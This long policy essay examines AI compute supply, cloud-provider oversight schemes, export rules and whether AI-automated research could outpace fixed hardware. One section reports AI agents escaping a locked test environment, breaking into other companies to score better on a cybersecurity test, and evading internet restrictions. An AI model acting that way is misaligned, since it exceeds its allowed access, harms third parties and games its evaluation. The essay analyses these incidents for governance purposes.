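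Nscale also has little experience building at this scale. ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* reports that Nscale had about 50,000 chips running, out of the 461,000 its contracts require. Even so, Anthropic used an option on 29 September to open negotiations over a second building at Monarch, which suggests it thought the first would probably go ahead.

Microsoft, Nscale's other important customer, withdrew from a $3.2 billion project near London after learning that the site would not get a grid connection until the 2030s, according to newmoney's *Η επόμενη φούσκα της AI*, which draws on the Financial Times. It also declined to take more capacity at Nscale's site in Texas. Figure, a robotics company, has since reserved part of that capacity for $3.5 billion, but will pay about half of it in shares, which Nscale would have to sell before it could spend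 the money on chips.

TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* reports that Lambda failed to secure a lease on a facility by the date in its contract with Anthropic. Either company can now end $34.9 billion of their $41.3 billion of agreements, which run until 2034. By 10 November neither had given notice of termination, and Anthropic said it did not currently intend to.

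The right to leave matters even if nobody uses it, because it gives either company a chance to renegotiate the price. Lambda could ask for more money or offer the capacity to someone else if chip rents have risen since August, and Anthropic could ask for a discount if they have fallen. If the missing lease is for the Texas building that Nvidia reportedly controls, Lambda presumably also needs Nvidia's agreement to keep its largest contract.

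Lenders had become nervous about the whole sector by then. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two listed neoclouds, fell by almost 30% and 40% in a month, although other bad news about Nvidia was also unsettling investors. Musk wrote on 25 October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres, and he predicted that many of the more than 200 neoclouds would fail. SpaceX competes with neoclouds for tenants, so he had reason to exaggerate, but Nscale's search for money fits his description.

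Anthropic disclosed that at the start of November nearly a quarter of its commitments, about $213.8 billion, either depended on conditions such as a supplier's financing, buildings or permits, or could already be terminated. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027. Neocloud failures would therefore take little capacity from Anthropic in the near future, but they would matter from late 2027, when the company hopes to replace what it rents from SpaceX at short notice.

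The suppliers most likely to benefit are those that don't need a guarantor. Between 26 October and 10 November, Anthropic raised its minimum commitments to Google and Microsoft by at least $9.1 billion. On 1 December, Hut 8 announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with an unnamed developer of frontier models, with no neocloud as intermediary. Hut 8 already had about 200 megawatts of connected power for the site and expects to finish the data centre in the second quarter of 2027. A lab that leases a building directly still has to find chips for it, but it no longer depends on an intermediary's ability to borrow.

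Neither deal proves that labs are abandoning neoclouds. But if the weaker neoclouds fail, labs will have fewer places to rent hardware, and hyperscalers will find it easier to withhold capacity. A lab that lists many suppliers in its prospectus is less independent than it appears if several of them rely on the same few guarantors.

### Cursor: a refusal

Shortages and refusals can look alike to a customer who has lost access. In Cursor's case the supplier gave its reason openly.

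Cursor lets programmers choose between models from several labs, and its appeal rested partly on that neutrality. In April 2026 it entered a partnership that gave it access to SpaceX's compute. The agreement also gave SpaceX an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion break-up fee, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. SpaceX used the option in June and completed the purchase on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor.

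Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* reports that SpaceX's purchase of Cursor triggered a change-of-ownership clause in OpenAI's contract. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and said Cursor would get none of its future models in the meantime. OpenAI said its past experience with Musk's companies meant it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and did not cite a chip shortage. As an example of that experience, Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* notes that Musk had admitted in court that xAI used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own.

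OpenAI also argued that more capable models had made it more accountable for how customers used them, and it named Astra, its next model. The decision somewhat resembles an outside check, since one company was withholding something from another because of the other's conduct. But the two are competitors whose leaders had just fought each other in court, and OpenAI sells a rival coding tool. Either a sincere worry about distillation or a wish to hurt a competitor would have led to the same decision, because distillation is itself a way of competing.

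The refusal was unlikely to change SpaceX's behaviour. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its users' traffic. Anthropic promised to increase the compute behind Claude in Cursor, and Cursor also has Grok and its own models. Users who want OpenAI's models can connect their own OpenAI account. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that they can also go through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. These routes are less convenient. For example, using their own account costs extra and does not work with Cursor's autocomplete or background agents.

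The episode mattered more as a warning to other applications. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* reproduces a post in which Truell complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". An application that relied on one lab for most of its traffic would have had about eleven weeks to rebuild its product. Cursor had also gone to SpaceX partly for compute, so making its hardware supply more secure put its supply of models at risk.

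### Telling a shortage from rivalry

Google has reportedly limited Meta's use of Gemini models because Google did not have enough capacity. Meta is one of the largest owners of compute in the world, but it can't run Gemini on its own chips because Google does not publish the model's weights. Meta's use of Gemini therefore depends on how much capacity Google can provide.

Lack of capacity is a plausible explanation, since Google was renting machines from SpaceX. But Google also competes with Meta in advertising and AI, and a supplier may claim a shortage because it would rather not admit that it prefers not to sell. A supplier that is really short of capacity should also limit customers it doesn't compete with, and relax the limits when new machines arrive, whereas one acting out of rivalry would keep its competitor's limit in place while serving others freely. Anthropic's session limits were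 consistent with a real shortage, since it raised them in May as soon as it had rented Colossus 1.

*Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (dpa-AFX, 2026) relays reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were supplying Anthropic with less capacity than it wanted because they increasingly saw it as a competitor. Anthropic was certainly short of compute, but the reported motive is harder to accept. Google and Microsoft both enlarged their contracts with Anthropic within weeks, and all three companies earn money when Claude sells.

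The two motives can also work together, with rivalry deciding who goes without in a shortage. A cloud company that has too few chips for all its customers will probably leave a competitor short before its own lab. Regulators who looked only for an outright refusal, like OpenAI's to Cursor, would miss this. They would need to see how the supplier divided its chips among all its customers, which companies rarely disclose.

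### Public compute beside one lab

Governments have tried to help those who cannot get hardware on the market by paying for it themselves. In the largest European plan, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025 for "AI gigafactories", very large data centres to be built with public and private money. It later spoke of building up to five, each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

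If each chip is as fast as a recent Nvidia or Google design, it equals roughly 2.3 H100s, and one gigafactory would have the equivalent of about 230,000 H100s. That is about a fifth of Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025. All five gigafactories together would nearly match Anthropic's capacity on that date, but they would do so several years later, and a whole continent's companies and researchers would share them. The €20 billion is little more than Anthropic now spends on compute in half a year.

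Europe's existing machines are much smaller. JUPITER, a supercomputer that opened in Jülich, Germany, in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of roughly the H100's generation, or 2% of Anthropic's estimated capacity.

The American government has concentrated on research. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives scientists time on government supercomputers and on cloud services that companies donate. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced a much larger machine, Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It would be about the size of one European gigafactory, but the department intends to use it for science rather than to sell model access to the public.

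None of these schemes could support a new frontier lab, but serving an existing model takes far less compute. On the assumptions of the cost example, a machine the size of JUPITER could serve about 1.5 trillion tokens a day from an open-weight model if its operators used it for nothing else. A government could therefore guarantee schools, hospitals or small companies access to a reasonably good model, whatever private hosts decided.

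A public provider would still have to buy its chips from Nvidia or one of its few competitors and wait for electricity. Unlike private sellers, it would have to justify its choice of users to the public. It could, for example, refuse computing time to a careless developer and explain why. A refusal would matter a good deal to a university group or a start-up, but very little to a frontier lab, which already rents far more computing capacity than these schemes offer.

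## Proposals to make compute a deliberate check

Public computing gives a government little leverage over a frontier lab, so the government would have to work through the companies that rent the lab its chips. Those companies can stop a lab by cutting off its access to chips, but in the cases so far they had no public duty to do so and answered to no regulator. Several proposals would impose legal duties on companies that rent out compute.

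### Treating a cloud company like a bank

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most detailed of these proposals. It would give large compute providers four roles similar to those of banks, which earn money from their customers but must by law check those customers' identities, keep records and report suspicious transactions.

| Role | What the provider does | How feasible it is |
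|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protects models and data from theft | Enough against opportunistic thieves, not against hackers backed by a state |
| Record keeping | Keeps data on customers and their use of chips | Providers already do this for billing |
| Verifying | Checks who the customer is and whether its use of the chips matches what it declared | Likely for the type and size of a large job, but not for its code or data |
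| Enforcing | Limits, suspends or ends access | Easy for a whole account, not yet possible for a single model |

The scheme would supplement the rules for labs. Regulators often learn about a training run only from the lab itself, so compute providers would give them a second source. The checks would burden few companies, because they would apply only to customers with enough chips to build or run a frontier model.

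Compute providers could also act without a law by writing safety conditions into their terms of service. Heim and colleagues welcome this, but a private company would then judge whether customers had met those conditions, as with Musk's claimed right to take back Anthropic's compute.

### One training run through the scheme

Suppose a law requires labs to notify the government before they train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (single multiplications or additions), and a lab asks a cloud company for 100,000 H100s for 90 days.

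Before handing over the chips, the provider establishes who the lab is and who ultimately owns it, and asks what the chips are for. It can also withhold the chips until the lab proves that it has notified the government.

The provider can then calculate how large the run could be by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the number of seconds. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training, and 90 days is 7.8 million seconds, so the lab could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of a chip's top speed, which would lower the total to 3.1 × 10²⁶. At that rate the lab would pass 10²⁵ operations on the third day and 10²⁶ on the 29th. The provider can therefore tell from its own order records that the lab might cross the legal limit.

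While the chips are running, the provider can measure their power consumption and the traffic between them. Some providers also record how busy each chip is. A large training run is recognisable because tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular ways and communicate little with the internet. A service that answers users would have much more internet traffic.

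The provider normally cannot see the code, the training data or the model, so it cannot tell whether the lab is training a chatbot or a model for designing viruses, or whether the lab has run a promised safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that providers will eventually be able to check such things through "confidential computing", in which protected hardware certifies facts about a job without revealing its contents, but the technology needs more development.

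In most cases the provider would hand over its records only when the law required it. For very large runs, regulators could demand a report in advance. The provider would also report use that didn't match what the lab had declared. If the lab had declared several small models but all 100,000 chips worked together for a month, the provider would ask for an explanation and, if unconvinced, alert the regulator. Depending on the rules, the provider might then slow the job, stop it or close the lab's account.

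Classifying a job is harder than measuring its size. Heim and colleagues cite software that sorted AI jobs into ten types of model with 95% accuracy. The researchers who trained the software mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, so it would probably be less accurate in a commercial data centre. Even at 95% accuracy, a provider that classified 1,000 large jobs would get about 50 wrong, and each mistake might lead it to accuse a customer of breaking the law.

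A lab could also disguise its work, though this would probably slow it down. It could also do the initial training with one provider and later stages with another so that neither saw the total compute, much as bank customers split a large payment to stay under a reporting limit. Anthropic already uses several suppliers for ordinary commercial reasons, so regulators would need all of them to report in the same format and someone to add up the figures.

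### What became law

Governments have adopted parts of this scheme, but mostly to control exports.

| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US customer identification rule (January 2024) | Makes cloud companies identify foreign customers and report their large training runs | Draft, with no final version known |
| US AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Requires licences for advanced chips worldwide | Never enforced, mostly rescinded in November 2026 |
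| US remote access rule (November 2026) | Requires licences when foreign data centres rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | In force, with time until mid-February for existing services |
| US Chip Security Act | Requires location or inventory checks on exported chips | Congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the defence act, but it is not yet law |
| EU AI Act | Adds duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | In force |
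| California's SB 53 | Sets safety duties for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 |

The customer identification rule came closest to the bank model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of these services would have had to verify their customers too.

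The draft would also have let the commerce secretary withhold compute. After an investigation, the secretary could have restricted or banned the accounts of a foreign person who repeatedly used American cloud services for cyberattacks, or of customers from a country where many people did so. This resembles an outside check, because an accountable official would withhold compute in response to somebody's conduct. But the power covered only foreign customers, so it would not have applied to OpenAI or Anthropic.

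The draft rested on two presidential orders. Trump's order of January 2021 covered customer identity, and Biden's order of 2023 added the reports on training runs. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, removing the basis for the training reports. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no progress after the public comment period closed in April 2024. A bill drafted for the U.S. Congress (2026) would order the Commerce Department to require such identity checks, which suggests the department had not done so by then.

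The AI Diffusion Rule was more ambitious. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it would have given companies and countries access to the best American models and to large clusters of chips if they accepted certain safety and security measures. The supply of compute would therefore have depended partly on the buyer's conduct. The rule would also have made companies keep at least half their compute in the United States. Its main purpose was to keep the technology away from malicious actors rather than to make labs develop it more cautiously.

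BIS announced in May 2025, just before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Industry and several allied governments had protested. The Commerce Department later drafted another rule requiring American approval for chip exports worldwide, but withdrew it in March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026). The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations until November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept one important part, its claim to control advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, wherever they go.

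Customer checks are now law where China is concerned. The rule that allowed H200 sales, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, required buyers to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. The November rule extended such checks to foreign data centres generally. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the November rule also requires a licence when a data centre's compute is used to train or supply models for Chinese companies, even if those companies do not rent the chips themselves.

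The US government has imposed record keeping and verification on data centres outside the United States, which makes Heim and colleagues' proposal look more practical than it did in 2024. It has also set a far stricter limit than lawmakers apply to labs. Running at 40% of top speed, the 758 H100s that the November rule allows would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. An American lab can run a thousand times as many chips at home without such a licence.

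### Checking where the chips are

The Chip Security Act concerns smuggling. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three ways to track chips: inspections, statements from the companies that hold them, and signals from the chips themselves.

Timing a signal can show roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which returns a reply that only that chip could have signed. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. In optical fibre, where signals are slower, the limit is about 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. The method can therefore show that a chip is still near a server in Malaysia, for example, but not which building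 it is in.

Chipmakers said different things in public and in private about whether the bill's tracking requirements could be met. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. An announcement by Nvidia supports Foster's account. Eastland reports that at the end of November the company said neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for American government audits.

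The bill gives the government broad freedom in how to use these methods. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March, in a version that did not require location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that this version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require any security mechanism and allowed "periodic" inspections, which a company could prepare for by moving smuggled chips elsewhere. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about the need for surprise inspections is sound.

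Location checks would make export controls harder to evade, but they would do little to restrain a lab whose chips are all in permitted locations, because a chip's location does not reveal who is using it or why. Remote shutdown would be a much stronger check, since whoever controlled it could stop even a lab that owned all its hardware. It would also be a very attractive target for hackers and dangerous if misused.

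### Thresholds that measure compute but do not withhold it

The EU and California use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could start imposing fines a year later.

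California's threshold is ten times higher. Developers above it must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, a very small sum for a company with Anthropic's revenue.

Both laws rely mainly on the lab to count and report its own operations. Neither requires a cloud company to check the lab's figures or cut off its access to compute. Heim and colleagues' scheme could be added to either law fairly easily, because the threshold and the duties already exist and only a second source for the lab's figures is missing.

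### Whether the scheme would work

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that training compute is a poor guide to risk. Newer small models often beat older large ones, and developers can improve a model after training by giving it tools or more time to compute each answer, which a count of training operations doesn't include. DeepSeek's V3, for example, trained for just under two months on its 2,048 H800s. On the assumptions used above, that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the European threshold.

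Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a threshold only has to identify the developers worth examining, and that a regulator can then test their models. California also counts the compute a developer uses to refine a model after its initial training. Providers can measure inference as well as training, which gives a rough idea of how many copies of a model are running and how fast. This reply works reasonably well for the largest labs, but poorly for a small lab that distils a dangerous ability from somebody else's model. The largest labs cross the thresholds anyway. Anthropic could have performed 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days with all the compute it had at the end of 2025.

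The providers' financial interests are another weakness. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and rent it compute, so they have little reason to look for violations. Banks have a similar conflict of interest, which regulators address by punishing banks that fail to report. The same approach could work for simple facts, such as how many chips a lab rented and for how long, because a provider's invoices are hard to falsify and a regulator could compare them with the lab's own report. Letting an investor judge whether a lab had behaved safely would be much riskier.

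Closer monitoring could also reveal a lab's trade secrets to a competitor. Google rents chips to Anthropic while training Gemini, and detailed records of how those chips communicate might show how Anthropic trains its models. A regulator would have to limit what providers collect and who at each provider can read it.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI have no outside provider for the chips their parent companies own. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests that large companies could also keep records of their internal use. Heim and colleagues say that a company should not escape the rules by calling its own lab something other than a customer. That would close the legal gap, but Google would still be reporting on itself, so someone independent would have to inspect its data centres. Without inspections, the scheme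 would supervise OpenAI and Anthropic more closely than Google and give those two companies another reason to acquire their own hardware.

Privacy objections are strongest against broad customer checks. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that collecting and sharing information about cloud customers would create new privacy risks and make American providers less competitive. Heim and colleagues would avoid much of this by covering only a handful of companies with enormous amounts of compute. They still think other countries would need to join, because labs could otherwise move their work to places with looser rules.

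The concentration of power is harder to deal with. If cloud companies had already had a legal duty to disconnect labs on a government's instruction, Hegseth could have used it against Anthropic. A statute could help by listing the permitted grounds and requiring a court order except in an emergency. It would also give courts definite terms to enforce, whereas Anthropic's suppliers in February had to guess what Hegseth's post required of them. But the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate" broadly enough to cover openly declared safety limits, so careful drafting offers only partial protection. The safest version would give governments broad visibility but very little power to order disconnections.

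### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training. In August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

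OpenAI and Anthropic presented these pauses as their own decisions. It is unclear whether any supplier pressured them privately, and one that did would have little reason to announce it. The episode is therefore not evidence that compute suppliers already act as a check on unsafe conduct.

Heim and colleagues' scheme would probably not have caught the July break-in either. Its reports depend on the size of a training run, whereas these agents were taking a test. A provider might have noticed unusual internet traffic, but it could not have seen what the agents were trying to do. Once it knew about the break-in, it could have closed OpenAI's account, though that would also have cut off every customer OpenAI served from those machines. Heim and colleagues say a provider should disable, for example, a model that spreads like a computer worm, but they concede that providers cannot yet target a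 single model without looking at the customer's code or data.

After the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that June, officials found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay the model's full release and offer it in restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026). Neither measure required a cloud company to withhold chips.

### Pacing the frontier without naming the tool

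More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the letter does not call for a pause. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The letter does not specify which tools, but they could include controls on compute. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a similarly unspecific statement from OpenAI, which hopes to help develop "tools and mechanisms" under the government's leadership.

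In his September essay, Amodei proposed independent evaluators working inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Later that month, six companies signed the voluntary White House accord, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these measures depends on a supplier withholding compute. Nvidia signed the accord, but a promise about its own internal controls does not oblige it to refuse chips to a careless lab.

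Other proposals do rely on compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for a worldwide "Compute Pause Button", a combination of technical controls, hardware tracing and regulation that would stop dangerous training by restricting access to chips. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* expresses less confidence that international restraint would work, but describes the labs' dependence on one supply chain as "a significant source of leverage".

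Compute could also help verify a pause that labs had agreed to themselves. Each lab would worry that its competitors were secretly continuing, and their word would not be enough to reassure it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the size and speed of training and inference compute among the facts a verification system might confirm. A cloud company could report whether a large training cluster had gone idle without learning anything about the model or having the right to switch the cluster off.

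A pause would be easiest to verify if it covered the initial training of large models. Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI and Anthropic suspended in 2026, is harder to recognise because the model spends much of the time generating answers, as it does when serving customers. A lab could also move the idle chips to inference for good commercial reasons, and an outsider would then have to distinguish that work from reinforcement learning. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by when models above a given level of capability are developed. Inspectors enforcing such a limit would have to test the models, because two labs could use the same number of chips and reach very different levels of capability.

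## Whether a lab could pull ahead without more compute

If AI systems come to do most AI research, one lab could get far ahead of another with the same number of chips. Its AI systems might do the work of thousands of extra researchers, find better training methods and improve its models quickly on the hardware it already has. A supplier that refused to sell it new chips would then hardly slow it down. Researchers call this possibility a software intelligence explosion. The main objection is that AI research depends on experiments, which need chips no matter who designs them.

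### Why experiments need chips

Researchers can seldom tell by reasoning alone whether an idea for a better training method will work, so they train one model with the change and one without it and compare the two. Testing on small models saves compute, but a method that helps a small model may do little for a large one. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, identifies this as a crux of the debate. If the most important ideas show their value only in large experiments, a lab with many researchers and few chips will have plenty of ideas it can't test.

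Experiments already take up most of the compute that labs spend on research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A lab with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it among these AI systems, their experiments and its customers.

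### What a hundredfold increase in research labour would do

Economists describe this problem with a formula called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Y is research output, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and a is the weight on compute. The number r determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r). Compute and labour are complements if s is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

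Suppose a is 0.5 and compute (K) and labour (L) both start at 1, so output is also 1. The lab then raises L to 100 while K stays fixed. If s is 0.5, then r is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 1.98. Output stays below 2 however much labour the lab adds. If s is 2, then r is 0.5 and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)², or about 30.

| Elasticity of substitution (s) | Output with 4 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
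|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 2.25 | 30 | No limit |

When s is low, most of the extra researchers wait for chips. When s is high, they can make up for missing chips by picking the most promising ideas, designing smaller experiments and learning more from each result.

Quadrupling the labour gives roughly a doubling for all four values of s. The results differ widely only for much larger increases in labour, the kind that forecasts of an explosion assume.

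### One dataset, two answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives a first estimate of s for frontier AI research. In their model, when s is above 1, an intelligence explosion also requires extra research effort to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. When s is below 1, an explosion could happen only if each advance made later ones so much easier that even a fixed human staff could set it off, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

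One study used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the price of labour relative to compute rises by 1%, a lab that minimises its costs will use s% more compute per employee. The study estimated s at 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

They then repeated the calculation, replacing a lab's raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. A near-frontier experiment is a test almost as large as the lab's biggest training run, so it needs more chips as models grow. This gave an s of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

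The two answers differ because one prices compute per unit and the other per experiment. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute while the price per unit fell, so they seemed to be replacing labor with a cheaper input. But models grew faster than chips got cheaper, and the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If compute is priced per experiment, labs were spending a growing share of their money on the input whose price was rising fastest, which suggests they could not replace it with labor.

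The data are too poor to show which version is right. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The figure for research compute is the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same year that is closer to nine to one in favour of experiments.

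A wrong ratio would not distort the result if the true ratio had stayed constant. Whitfill and Wu warn that if it changed, their result for near-frontier experiments "could be badly wrong", because they in effect assumed that the number of those experiments never changed. Their assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which probably pulls the estimate towards zero.

The estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to method. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although it changes the inputs from substitutes to complements. The change may matter less in practice than it sounds, because with a at 0.5, an s of 0.89 would still let output rise roughly 300-fold before a lack of compute stopped it. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham's paper, which calls their earlier findings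 "inconclusive".

### Could software keep improving on fixed hardware?

The most developed case that a lab could pull ahead without more compute comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that progress could accelerate on constant hardware because experiments become more efficient. If a new method halves the compute a test needs, the same chips can run twice as many tests.

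A more efficient method lets a lab run more tests on a model of fixed ability with the same chips. It is less clear that the lab can run more tests near the frontier, because it will also use the method in its next full-size model, and a test at a tenth of that model's size still needs a tenth of its chips. The lab then gets better models, but not more near-frontier experiments.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that even if compute and labour are complements, the ceiling on how much research can speed up may be high. With r at −0.2, which makes the elasticity of substitution, s, about 0.83, research could speed up around 30-fold before a lack of compute prevented further acceleration. This is a fair reply to the claim that complementarity rules out rapid progress. But a lab would need unlimited labour to reach that ceiling,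 and in this example a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up research only sixfold.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same time. These estimates are their judgements, and they assume that AI has already fully automated AI research.

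Ho and Whitfill (2025), writing for Epoch AI, are more sceptical. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* shows that compute can be a bottleneck even if s is exactly 1. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, 1% more labour adds only about a third of a percent to that effort. That cuts the returns to automated research to roughly a third, too low for progress to be self-reinforcing. In the worked example, a hundredfold increase in labour would produce a gain of 4.6 times instead of 10 if a were two thirds rather than 0.5.

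The best methods may also work best in large training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured progress in software might come from a handful of changes that help more at larger training scales. A lab with fixed hardware would benefit less from them. But the article also finds that some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software improves, and correcting that makes a software intelligence explosion look more likely.

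Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of dependence on scale, in which a model's capability is min(A, T) × T. A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, better algorithms increase capability until A reaches 10 and capability reaches 100, but further improvements have no effect. Doubling T would raise the maximum capability to 400.

They also explain why a real lab might escape such a ceiling. Labs may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected to keep getting more chips. A lab limited to its current hardware would have a reason to look for methods that suit that hardware, as university groups already do to some extent. Losing access to new chips could therefore slow a lab a good deal at first, but less once it has redirected its research.

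Labs could settle much of this argument themselves. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

### How close AI research is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to calculate whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more staff or compute. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their estimates, 1% more research effort eventually makes software about 1% more efficient, and 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. For better models to keep accelerating progress on their own, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at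 least about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive. The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude's score rose by 16 points from February 2025 to the release of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's staff said Claude had made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

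Even 9% is probably too high. The fourfold figure is the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 employees, and in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. Staff productivity is also only part of research effort. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may have added more per point than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

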